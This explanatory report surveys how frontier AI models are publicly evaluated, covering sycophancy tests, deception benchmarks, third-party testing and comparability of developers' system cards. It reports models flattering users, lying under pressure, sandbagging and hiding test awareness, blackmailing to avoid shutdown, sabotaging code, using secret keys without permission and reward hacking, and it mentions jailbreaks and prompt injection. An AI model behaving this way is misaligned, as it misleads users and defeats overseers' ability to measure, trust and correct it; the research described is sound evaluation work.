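# Public, Repeatable Evaluation of Frontier AI Models: Institutions and Designs

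## What counts as a public, repeatable measure

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI language model to side with its user at the expense of accuracy. In one common form, the model answers a question correctly, then drops that answer when the user objects. Sycophancy is one of several behaviours that concern people who study frontier models, along with deception, manipulation and unauthorised action. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance available at the time. An outsider might reasonably ask whether this year's models drop correct answers less often than last year's.

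In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models write arguments for the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. The model then answered each question in a fresh session, and if it was correct, the researchers showed it one of the arguments and asked again. Their "answer flip rate" is the probability that the second answer is wrong, given that the first was right. Averaged over arguments of different lengths, this rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a spread that accuracy scores alone do not capture.

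Those figures cannot settle the question about last year, because a flip rate depends heavily on how the tester objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 scripted exchanges with eleven frontier models. In one part of the study, the models judged short moral vignettes. When the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, the rate of changed verdicts rose above the no-objection rate by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 13.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the increases were 4.7 points for GPT-5 mini and 21.7 for Haiku. The researchers did not treat any verdict as the true one, so these figures measure how often the models changed their verdicts, not how often they were wrong. Someone who compared last year's rate from one paper with this year's from another could easily mistake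 a change of wording for a change in the models.

An outsider who wants to compare models from two years would need those models to face the same questions and the same objections. The outsider would also need an explanation of the scoring, some reason to trust whoever ran the test, and a place to look up the results.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester sets it up to do its best. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes heavy use of one type, described in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden somewhere in a target computer system. A behavioural evaluation, also called a propensity evaluation, tests what a model tends to do in given conditions, and the objection test is an example. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero,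 Li and colleagues (2026) also informally distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do.

A safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections around a model withstand misuse. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

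Guidance for testers has so far concentrated on capabilities. OpenAI's playbook covers claims about capability, safeguards and comparisons between models, but a footnote leaves claims about propensity unresolved. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes propensity evaluations. It is a first guide to good practice, agreed by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

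Behaviour needs its own treatment partly because measuring it takes more trials. A single success can establish a capability. If a model finds the flag once, without having come across a leaked answer, then it can find the flag, even if it fails nine other times. A single flip under pressure shows only that a model sometimes gives way, and measuring how often takes many trials. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on a vignette 21 times before applying any pressure. A model looked certain if all 21 verdicts agreed, but one that gives the other verdict 13% of the time would still produce such a run about once in twenty attempts. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take roughly 300 agreeing answers.

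A rate also needs a baseline. Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again, and Haiku 4.5 did this as much as 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems. Huang and Zhang therefore replayed each exchange without the user's objection and counted only the difference. Even with a baseline, a rate holds only for the conditions tested. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models would misuse dangerous tools if they had them, reports low rates for some models under standard conditions, including 2.2% for OpenAI's o3. Under pressure, such models reached rates of up to 59.3%.

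A further difficulty is that less of a behaviour is not always better. In the usual statistical model of a capability test, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the subject's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, so more ability always raises the chance of success. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product. Success is then likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They tried the method on four tendencies, including risk aversion but not sycophancy.

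The pattern does seem to fit sycophancy, though. A model that never changes its answer is no use to someone who has spotted a real mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position endorsed by a user with how often they adopted one endorsed by a source described as reliable. Models that gave way less to users also tended to revise their answers less in response to the source. A falling flip rate may therefore mean that a model is becoming less responsive to correction in general.

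### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, arranges testing along a spectrum of independence. In first-party testing, the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) does the testing itself. In second-party testing, outsiders do it under contract, and in third-party testing, the testers are independent. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, argued against relying on the developer in a speech reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. At present, she said, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

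Government institutes are hard to place on this spectrum because they are public bodies that test unreleased models by arrangement with the developers. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, classes UK AISI as a second party, alongside OpenAI's own network of outside testers. UK AISI calls itself a third party, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites its work and that of its American counterpart as examples of third-party assessment. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, choose neither category and describe reports by UK AISI and two evaluation organisations, METR and Apollo Research, as "cooperative".

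Other sources use "third-party" even more broadly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same company. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, uses the term for assessments that its member firms arrange. In the plainest usage, a third-party evaluator is any organisation that tests a model and is neither its developer nor part of the developer. This definition includes both government institutes and paid contractors, so a reader still has to ask who paid for the work and who could have withheld the report.

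### Five conditions

A public, repeatable measure is a documented test that evaluators apply in the same way to successive models, publishing the results whatever they show. This working definition has five conditions.

1. The evaluators state the construct, the concept they mean to measure, before they begin. For the objection test, the construct has to separate dropping a right answer from correcting a wrong one. A single flip rate counts the two alike. The International Network also asks evaluators to say what they have left out, since a narrow construct supports only narrow claims.

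2. They fix the protocol and document it. The protocol includes the questions, the number of trials, the scoring rules and the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which they test the model. Small details can matter a great deal: Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming a particular answer in the scripted objection raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Consistent practices here are "only beginning to emerge", according to the American standards institute in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

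3. The result does not depend on the developer's word. Either an outsider runs the test, or outsiders can check the developer's run against full records of it. A score that appears only in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, does not meet this condition. Such reports can give few details of how the developer reached its results, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes.

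4. The evaluators apply the test to successive models. Reuel and colleagues make this part of what a benchmark is, namely standardised data, tasks and metrics that allow comparison across models and over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a practical reason, which is that developers keep changing their systems and an assessment from a single date soon becomes outdated.

5. They publish on a schedule, whatever the result. Otherwise a gap in the series might mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody disliked the answer. Preregistration goes part of the way. UK AISI reviews and approves its planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it starts work on a new model. That commits the institute to a method in advance, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to publish.

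The two studies of answer-flipping do well on the first three conditions. Their designs are explicit, and people outside the companies ran both studies. But each covers one group of models at one time, so neither provides a series of results over time.

Repeating a test differs from reproducing a result or comparing two models. Repeating a test means running it again, on a new model or on the same one later. Reproducing a result means following someone else's documentation to test the same model and getting the same figure, within the margin that chance allows. Reproduction can fail for mundane reasons. The International Network warns that a model's outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and that two hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

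Comparing two models' scores assumes that any difference comes from the models and not from the testing. Repeating a test every year does not guarantee this. METR, which estimates the length of task that AI agents can complete, faced this problem when it enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and retested models under the new setup.

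The purpose of a test determines how much of its setup should stay constant. The International Network wants identical scoring in every case but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to get each model's best performance. That suits capability tests. But in a behavioural test, such as one of how models respond to an objection, the prompt is part of the condition under study, so rewording it for each model would make the results impossible to compare.

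### From choosing a subject to keeping the test alive

Producing such a measure takes several steps, and each can fail. Someone first has to choose what to measure, and a behaviour that no institution prioritises goes unmeasured even if it would be easy to test. Someone then has to build the test, which may measure a related trait instead of the intended one. For example, a test that favours a low flip rate (how often a model changes its answer) can reward obstinacy.

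Evaluators also need access to the model. Huang and Zhang sent their requests to the companies' ordinary public services, which can be enough for released models. Before release, an evaluator depends on the developer, which may allow too little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with an ordinary user. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model may have noticed the test even if it doesn't say so. Another language model often grades the replies, and its mistakes affect the result unless people check a sample. Human checking can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers had removed the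 successes that relied on shortcuts.

Publication fails when results come out late, without their method, or not at all. A published measure then needs continual upkeep. Once test questions circulate, they can enter a model's training data, or a model with web access can look them up, and either contaminates the scores. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping some questions or scenarios secret, known as held-out items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has begun a programme that tests models on such blind data, starting with models that handle images as well as text. Secrecy is hard to keep when the test runs on the developer's own servers, and UK AISI mentions guarantees against logging as one protection. Models also improve until nearly all score alike and the test no longer separates them. Someone then has to write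 new items and run the older models again, and the series stops if nobody has the money or the mandate to do it.

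## Who tests frontier models, and for what

The main kinds of tester choose their subjects for different reasons. Developers test for the dangers named in their own policies and for faults that might embarrass them or put off customers. Independent evaluators tend to specialise in one class of risk. Government institutes prioritise national security, and academics need results new enough to publish. A behaviour that fits none of these purposes well may get one study and no follow-up.

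### How each group came to its subject

Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond to any they find. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated fuller frameworks. These frameworks usually tie extra precautions to what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so a developer needs capability tests to know whether the precautions apply. They rarely require comparable precautions for a model that tends to flatter users.

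Developers also test behaviour. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house behavioural tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to support human misuse. The companies switched off some external safeguards for the exercise, so the results may not describe the products that people use.

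A developer can also study conversations with real users, which outsiders cannot see. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes a study in which Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations where people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Nobody else can check these percentages, because Anthropic defined the behaviour, built the classifier and holds the conversations.

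METR, an independent evaluator, focuses on how much an AI agent can do by itself. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR does so because it worries about systems that could act for long periods without supervision.

Apollo Research tests models for deception, including sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging would undermine the capability tests that safety frameworks depend on. OpenAI reports that Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead the company to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised it was in an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the threat,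 so the correct answers are weaker evidence of honesty.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, builds tools for finding and examining unexpected behaviour in AI systems. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both run many models through capability benchmarks and publish the scores side by side, so outsiders can already compare the capabilities of successive models. Epoch AI aims to measure how fast the field is moving, while Artificial Analysis mainly serves people choosing a model and also compares price and speed.

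Government institutes focus mainly on security. In one of UK AISI's hacking exercises on simulated networks, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. A government can use a figure like that to judge what a well-funded attacker might gain. The institutes also do some work on model behaviour. A UK AISI researcher and four others wrote *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), about models that sabotage code or assist fraud.

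Academic venues have published much of the work on sycophancy, including the studies of answer-flipping described earlier. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha) adds a multiple-choice test that measures how easily a model gives way to doubt, a claim of authority or an explicit wrong suggestion, and whether it accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. Researchers can publish a new test of this kind, but they often can't publish the results of running last year's test on this year's models.

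### What developers and outsiders report

The most detailed comparison of developers' and outsiders' reporting concerns the social effects of AI. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers reported on both their own models and other companies'. The researchers gathered this material between July and October 2025 and interviewed ten people from model developers.

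They scored each report on seven subjects, using a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that the report contains no evaluation of the subject.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 means a concrete result without enough information about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

An adapted version of the scale for environmental and financial costs covers details such as hardware and energy use. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score to 85% of them.

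| Subject | Developers' release reports with no evaluation | Third-party results in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions in data and content moderation | 92% | 0 |

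Sensitive content accounts for about half of third-party results, and developers cover it more often than any other subject. The interviews suggest why. One participant said companies worry about their reputations and corporate risk management already covers toxic output, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. Another said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

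Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. That gap exaggerates how much less thorough the developers are. A developer's report scores 0 for every subject it leaves out, whereas a third-party source is scored only on the subjects it covers. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, and reviewers normally expect a paper to explain its method.

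Bias illustrates the effect. Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages for bias work out to about 0.7 across all 186 release reports, but only 61 of them evaluated bias, and those 61 average about 2.1. Developers who report on bias usually give concrete results. The larger problem is that two-thirds of the reports omit it.

Coverage also differs between companies and over time. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, the highest of any developer, while xAI scored 0 on every one. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said companies keep quiet about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The overall average fell to 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 for the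 11 models released in the following quarter.

These scores measure how fully a test was reported, so a badly designed test can still earn a 3 if its report is detailed. The seven subjects also leave out deception, manipulation and unauthorised action, and Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because they covered other domains, such as biosecurity. The study's findings therefore bear on behavioural risks only by analogy. Outsiders supplied hundreds of results on bias, which they can test by putting questions to a released model, but none on the treatment of content moderators, because only the companies have that information. Sycophancy is more like bias, since anyone with access to a released model can test for it.

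### What researchers choose to study

Published research might make up for what developers leave out of their release reports. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. They came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The researchers used an OpenAI model to help classify the papers, and classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability.

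They then searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas where deployed systems could do serious harm or expose companies to lawsuits. The areas included medicine, finance, misinformation, factual errors and behaviour. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they credited each institution by its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis, 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) fell into the eight areas, compared with 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%).

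Both percentages are shares of all research on generative AI, including papers about making models faster or more accurate, so they do not mean that 96% of corporate safety research ignores these areas. The raw numbers are more informative for behaviour, where Strauss and colleagues found 6 corporate and 16 academic papers, none of which dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

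Even those numbers probably understate the work that existed. The keywords for behaviour included sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking (earning a high score through an unintended shortcut), but not deception or unauthorised action, so a paper on either could go uncounted. The researchers excluded system cards, where developers publish some of their behavioural tests, and did not collect papers directly from Meta's website. Their data end in March 2025, before most of the behavioural tests discussed below appeared.

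Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts possible catastrophes from future AI ahead of present harms. Commercial incentives plausibly discourage a company from publishing evidence against its own products. They explain less about universities, whose share was only two percentage points higher. The researchers argue that concern about catastrophe spread from the companies into academic centres, but counting papers cannot establish why people wrote them. Access to data offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, because researchers who want to study how chatbots affect people over months need records of real use, which the companies hold.

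### What the guidance covers

New evaluators who look for instructions will find more help with capabilities than with behaviour. The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produced in July 2026 deals with automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and describes those it covers as largely tests of capability. Its scope excludes six other kinds of work:

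- safeguard testing
- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps
- expert assessment of specialised skills
- propensity evaluations
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's performance
- the newer field of "open-world" evaluations

The document refers readers to guidance published elsewhere on agentic, uplift and open-world evaluations, but not on propensity evaluations. The network says it may address the excluded areas later. Some limit on scope is understandable in a first document, and the network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. Even so, an organisation that followed the document closely would gain experience in measuring capabilities but not behaviour.

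The same document partly explains the imbalance. It warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score. Software can check the answer to a chemistry question against a key, but judging whether a reply manipulated someone requires an agreed definition of manipulation and a grader, human or artificial, that applies it consistently.

OpenAI gives another reason in the playbook footnote that sets aside claims about misalignment and propensity. It says evaluators need to learn more about how the harness affects such claims. For capability tests, it advises using the strongest credible harness, because a weak one may hide what the model can do. That advice does not carry over to tests of behaviour, because a harness that lets a model work for longer also gives it more chances to misbehave, and perhaps new ways of doing so. If an evaluator improves the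 harness and then sees more unauthorised actions, the model's tendencies may have changed, or it may just have had more opportunities.

### Public series on six behaviours

Some organisations already publish behavioural results for many models. The most developed series, Scale Labs' *MASK*, covers deception. The data company Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, to test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The ranking uses 500 private items. In most of them, the tester first asks a neutral question three times. If the three answers agree and fit with the answers to two related questions, the tester treats them as the model's belief. The tester also gives the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the two claims.

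A mismatch between a model's statement and its belief counts as a lie, so a model that is sincerely mistaken does not lose points. The published honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the proportion of items on which the model lied. The score also gives full credit for evasive replies and for items on which the model had no settled belief, which together make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A model with a score of 60% and a 30% share of such responses would have stated its actual belief on only 30% of the items. Leaderboard scores range from below 43% to above 96%.

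Scale also released a public set that matches the private one, so that it can detect models that have learned the public questions. Models whose results are too close to separate statistically can share a rank. The prompt writers tested their prompts on seven models from 2024 to find prompts that worked against those models in particular, so the seven may look worse than they should beside later models.

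The Center for AI Safety also tests frontier models itself and publishes the results on a dashboard, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The dashboard's Risk Index averages six tests, and a lower score means a safer model. Three of the tests concern deception or harmful action: MASK, Machiavelli (a set of text-based scenarios) and a measure of deliberate harm in text adventure games. The others cover dangerous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and overconfidence. When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth. Because the index is an average, a model that became harder to jailbreak but lied more often could keep the same score.

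Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tracks risk indices for hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index recorded for any model rose by 31% in hacking and 38% in biology over a year. Concordia's monitoring also includes honesty scores from MASK, so two of the broader programmes rely on the same test for much of their evidence about lying.

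*Syco-bench* publishes charts of four sycophancy tests. They measure how far a model takes the user's side in an argument with a friend, how far its opinions follow the user's, how much it favours ideas attributed to the user, and whether it goes along with delusional statements. Each model runs with and without the instructions its provider adds on its own website, which helps separate the model's behaviour from the effect of those instructions. A broader leaderboard, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, covers 37 behaviours in six categories, including honesty and non-manipulation. It counts sycophancy under honesty.

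The most direct evidence of change over time comes from tests of manipulation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) retests whether models will try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. Newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with the extreme requests, an improvement on earlier ones, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any persuasion request in the evaluation without a jailbreak. The test measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds.

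At least two quite different tests address delusion. In Spiral-Bench, a second model plays an impressionable user through 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 only 22.4 (*Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*). *DelusionEval* (2026) draws on real episodes in which users suffered psychological harm. Larger or newer models did not consistently do better on it, and models gave substantially more harmful responses in longer conversations. Spiral-Bench could miss some of that increase because its conversations end at 20 turns. Neither test measures emotional dependence on a chatbot, which may develop over weeks without any false belief.

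Researchers have published case studies of unauthorised action by models in two successive years. The 2025 report included experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and Lynch and colleagues describe four further kinds of failure in their 2026 update. New scenarios help reveal problems nobody had thought to test for, but they do not show whether earlier problems have become rarer. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the blackmail scenario on the newer models and account for the possibility that the models' training data described it.

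Evaluators often find reward hacking while testing for something else, as METR did in its review of GPT-5.4. Correcting for it improves the capability estimate but does not give a rate of reward hacking that readers could compare across models.

In the table, "or later" marks a date inferred from the newest models named in a series. A series may still exist where the entry is "None identified", since researchers publish such work in many places.

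| Behaviour | Who has measured it | Public series | Models covered | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Nikeghbal and colleagues; Huang and Zhang; Sinha; Anthropic and OpenAI | *Syco-bench*; part of *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations* | 7 and 11 in the first two studies; totals for the series unconfirmed | 2026 for the studies; unconfirmed for the series |
| Deception | Apollo Research; Scale AI; Center for AI Safety | MASK; Center for AI Safety dashboard | At least 67 models and settings in MASK | MASK: May 2025 or later; dashboard: late 2025 or later |
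| Manipulation | Kowal and colleagues | Their repeated persuasion test; part of *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations* | GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the persuasion test | February 2026 for the persuasion test |
| Reward hacking | METR, while checking capability results | None identified | GPT-5.4 in the case described | 2026 |
| Unauthorised action | *PropensityBench*; Lynch and colleagues | Yearly case studies with changing scenarios; harmful actions in games on the Center for AI Safety dashboard | Models from several developers in the 2025 case studies | Summer 2026 for the case studies |
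| Encouragement of delusion or dependence | Sam Paech, who created Spiral-Bench; *DelusionEval* | Spiral-Bench for delusion; none identified for dependence | GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, among others, in Spiral-Bench | Spiral-Bench: August 2025 or later; *DelusionEval*: August 2026 |

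## Why developers' pre-release tests do not form a public record

A system card for a major release can contain dozens of test results, several of them about behaviour, but readers can seldom compare cards from successive releases to see how a behaviour has changed. Developers run the tests, often within a few weeks, to decide whether to release a particular model. A test can inform that decision well even if its result can't be compared with last year's.

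### Tests for a release decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. Staff ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experts inside the company also chatted with each new model to check for anything that seemed wrong. Safety evaluations tested mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause, and a bad result could block the launch. If the model passed, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by how people rate and use them. OpenAI was also extending its tests for deception and false statements, but used these more to track progress than to block a launch.

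The obvious comparison for a release decision is between the new model and the one it will replace. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 and the faster version with GPT-4o. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could join these comparisons into a longer series only if the older scores still held under the newer conditions. OpenAI warns against assuming this for its tests of harmful requests, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

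In both cards, the scores for earlier models may also come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. One name can cover two versions at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, ChatGPT users received a new GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, the company's programming tool, kept the July version.

Developers also drop tests that nearly every model passes. For this reason, OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would soon stop publishing its standard test of disallowed content. The company has since retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Such tests would still be useful in a public record because they could show that a later model had got worse.

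The replacements are harder, and OpenAI builds some of them around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to check whether a fix has worked, but it tends to favour the newer model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on ten prompts out of a hundred, with no failures in common. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, and the gap between the two models can mislead as well.

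Developers' safety frameworks do little to hold them to a fixed method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" left developers free to decide later what they would do, and some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The researchers concluded that the frameworks may work better for internal improvement than for outside accountability. However, they assessed written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents.

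### How scores on one coding benchmark drifted

Changes in method are easiest to see on a public test. Developers used to quote their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, when they released a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran it differently, and Anthropic changed its own setup several times.

| Model | How the developer ran the test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
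| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, without the planning tool and with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same setup as Claude 4, averaged over 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning switched on, averaged over 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 trials |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 tasks, averaged over 4 trials |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, with command-line, file and submission tools, averaged over 10 trials |

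Leaving out tasks can move a score by a few points. A model that passes 70% of 477 tasks has passed about 334. On the full 500 it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it passed.

Running more trials makes an average score more precise without changing its expected value. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so an average of 25 trials has two-fifths of the random error of an average of 4. Tools and reasoning are more troublesome because they can change the expected score itself, and nobody knows by how much until someone runs the same model with and without them.

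How a developer combines attempts can matter just as much. On AIME, a mathematics competition that developers also use as a test, OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 attempts for o1 but from 8 for o3. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its majority answer would be right about 95% of the time with 64 attempts and 71% with 8, counting a tie as half correct.

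Developers can make these changes without meaning to mislead. If a technical fault spoils some of the planned trials, a team that is about to launch a model may average the rest instead of starting again. Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion, particularly when results are listed side by side. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a table of SWE-bench Verified scores in which only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 appear to share a setup.

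OpenAI eventually concluded that the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal about software development. While it was in use, outsiders could at least check developers' results because its tasks were public. A reader who doubts a company's comparison on an open benchmark can often find another comparison from Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis.

### Why private behavioural tests suffer more

Nobody outside the company can do the same for a private behavioural test. To estimate how GPT-6 Astra would behave in Codex, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of the tool. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. An automatic monitor looked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, for actions such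 as using a secret key without permission, and Sol received 73.

Both models went through the same process, so comparing them is informative. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, although the models may sometimes have been aware without showing it in their reasoning.

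Comparisons with earlier releases are much weaker. OpenAI had increased the number of misalignment categories it tracked from 6 to 11. Astra's 34 flags amount to 0.063% of tasks, so even a small change in what the monitor counts could outweigh a real change in behaviour. An outsider could not run last year's models under the new rules without the employees' conversations and the monitor.

Capability scores also remain more useful than misbehaviour rates when test methods differ, because readers can treat the best credible score as a minimum, while a misbehaviour rate holds only for the conditions tested. Even the way a tester combines attempts can make a rare behaviour look common. If a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts and the tester counts a scenario as failed when any of 15 attempts goes wrong, about 14% of scenarios will fail. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to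 attack, used this kind of measure for prompt injection. It estimated that 15 attempts would produce at least one successful attack in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. A reader who compared those figures with per-attempt rates would badly misjudge both models.

Private tests can contain errors that only the developer can find. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a score of 0.868 for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies permit. The company also corrected health results for Astra within three weeks of publishing them, updated some of the alignment tests, and added Astra's new scores. A change log in the card records these revisions. That is good practice, but readers still depend on the company to notice the mistakes.

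### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer's tests can also miss a behaviour altogether. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode.

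In a fuller account published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also seemed to make the sycophancy worse in some cases.

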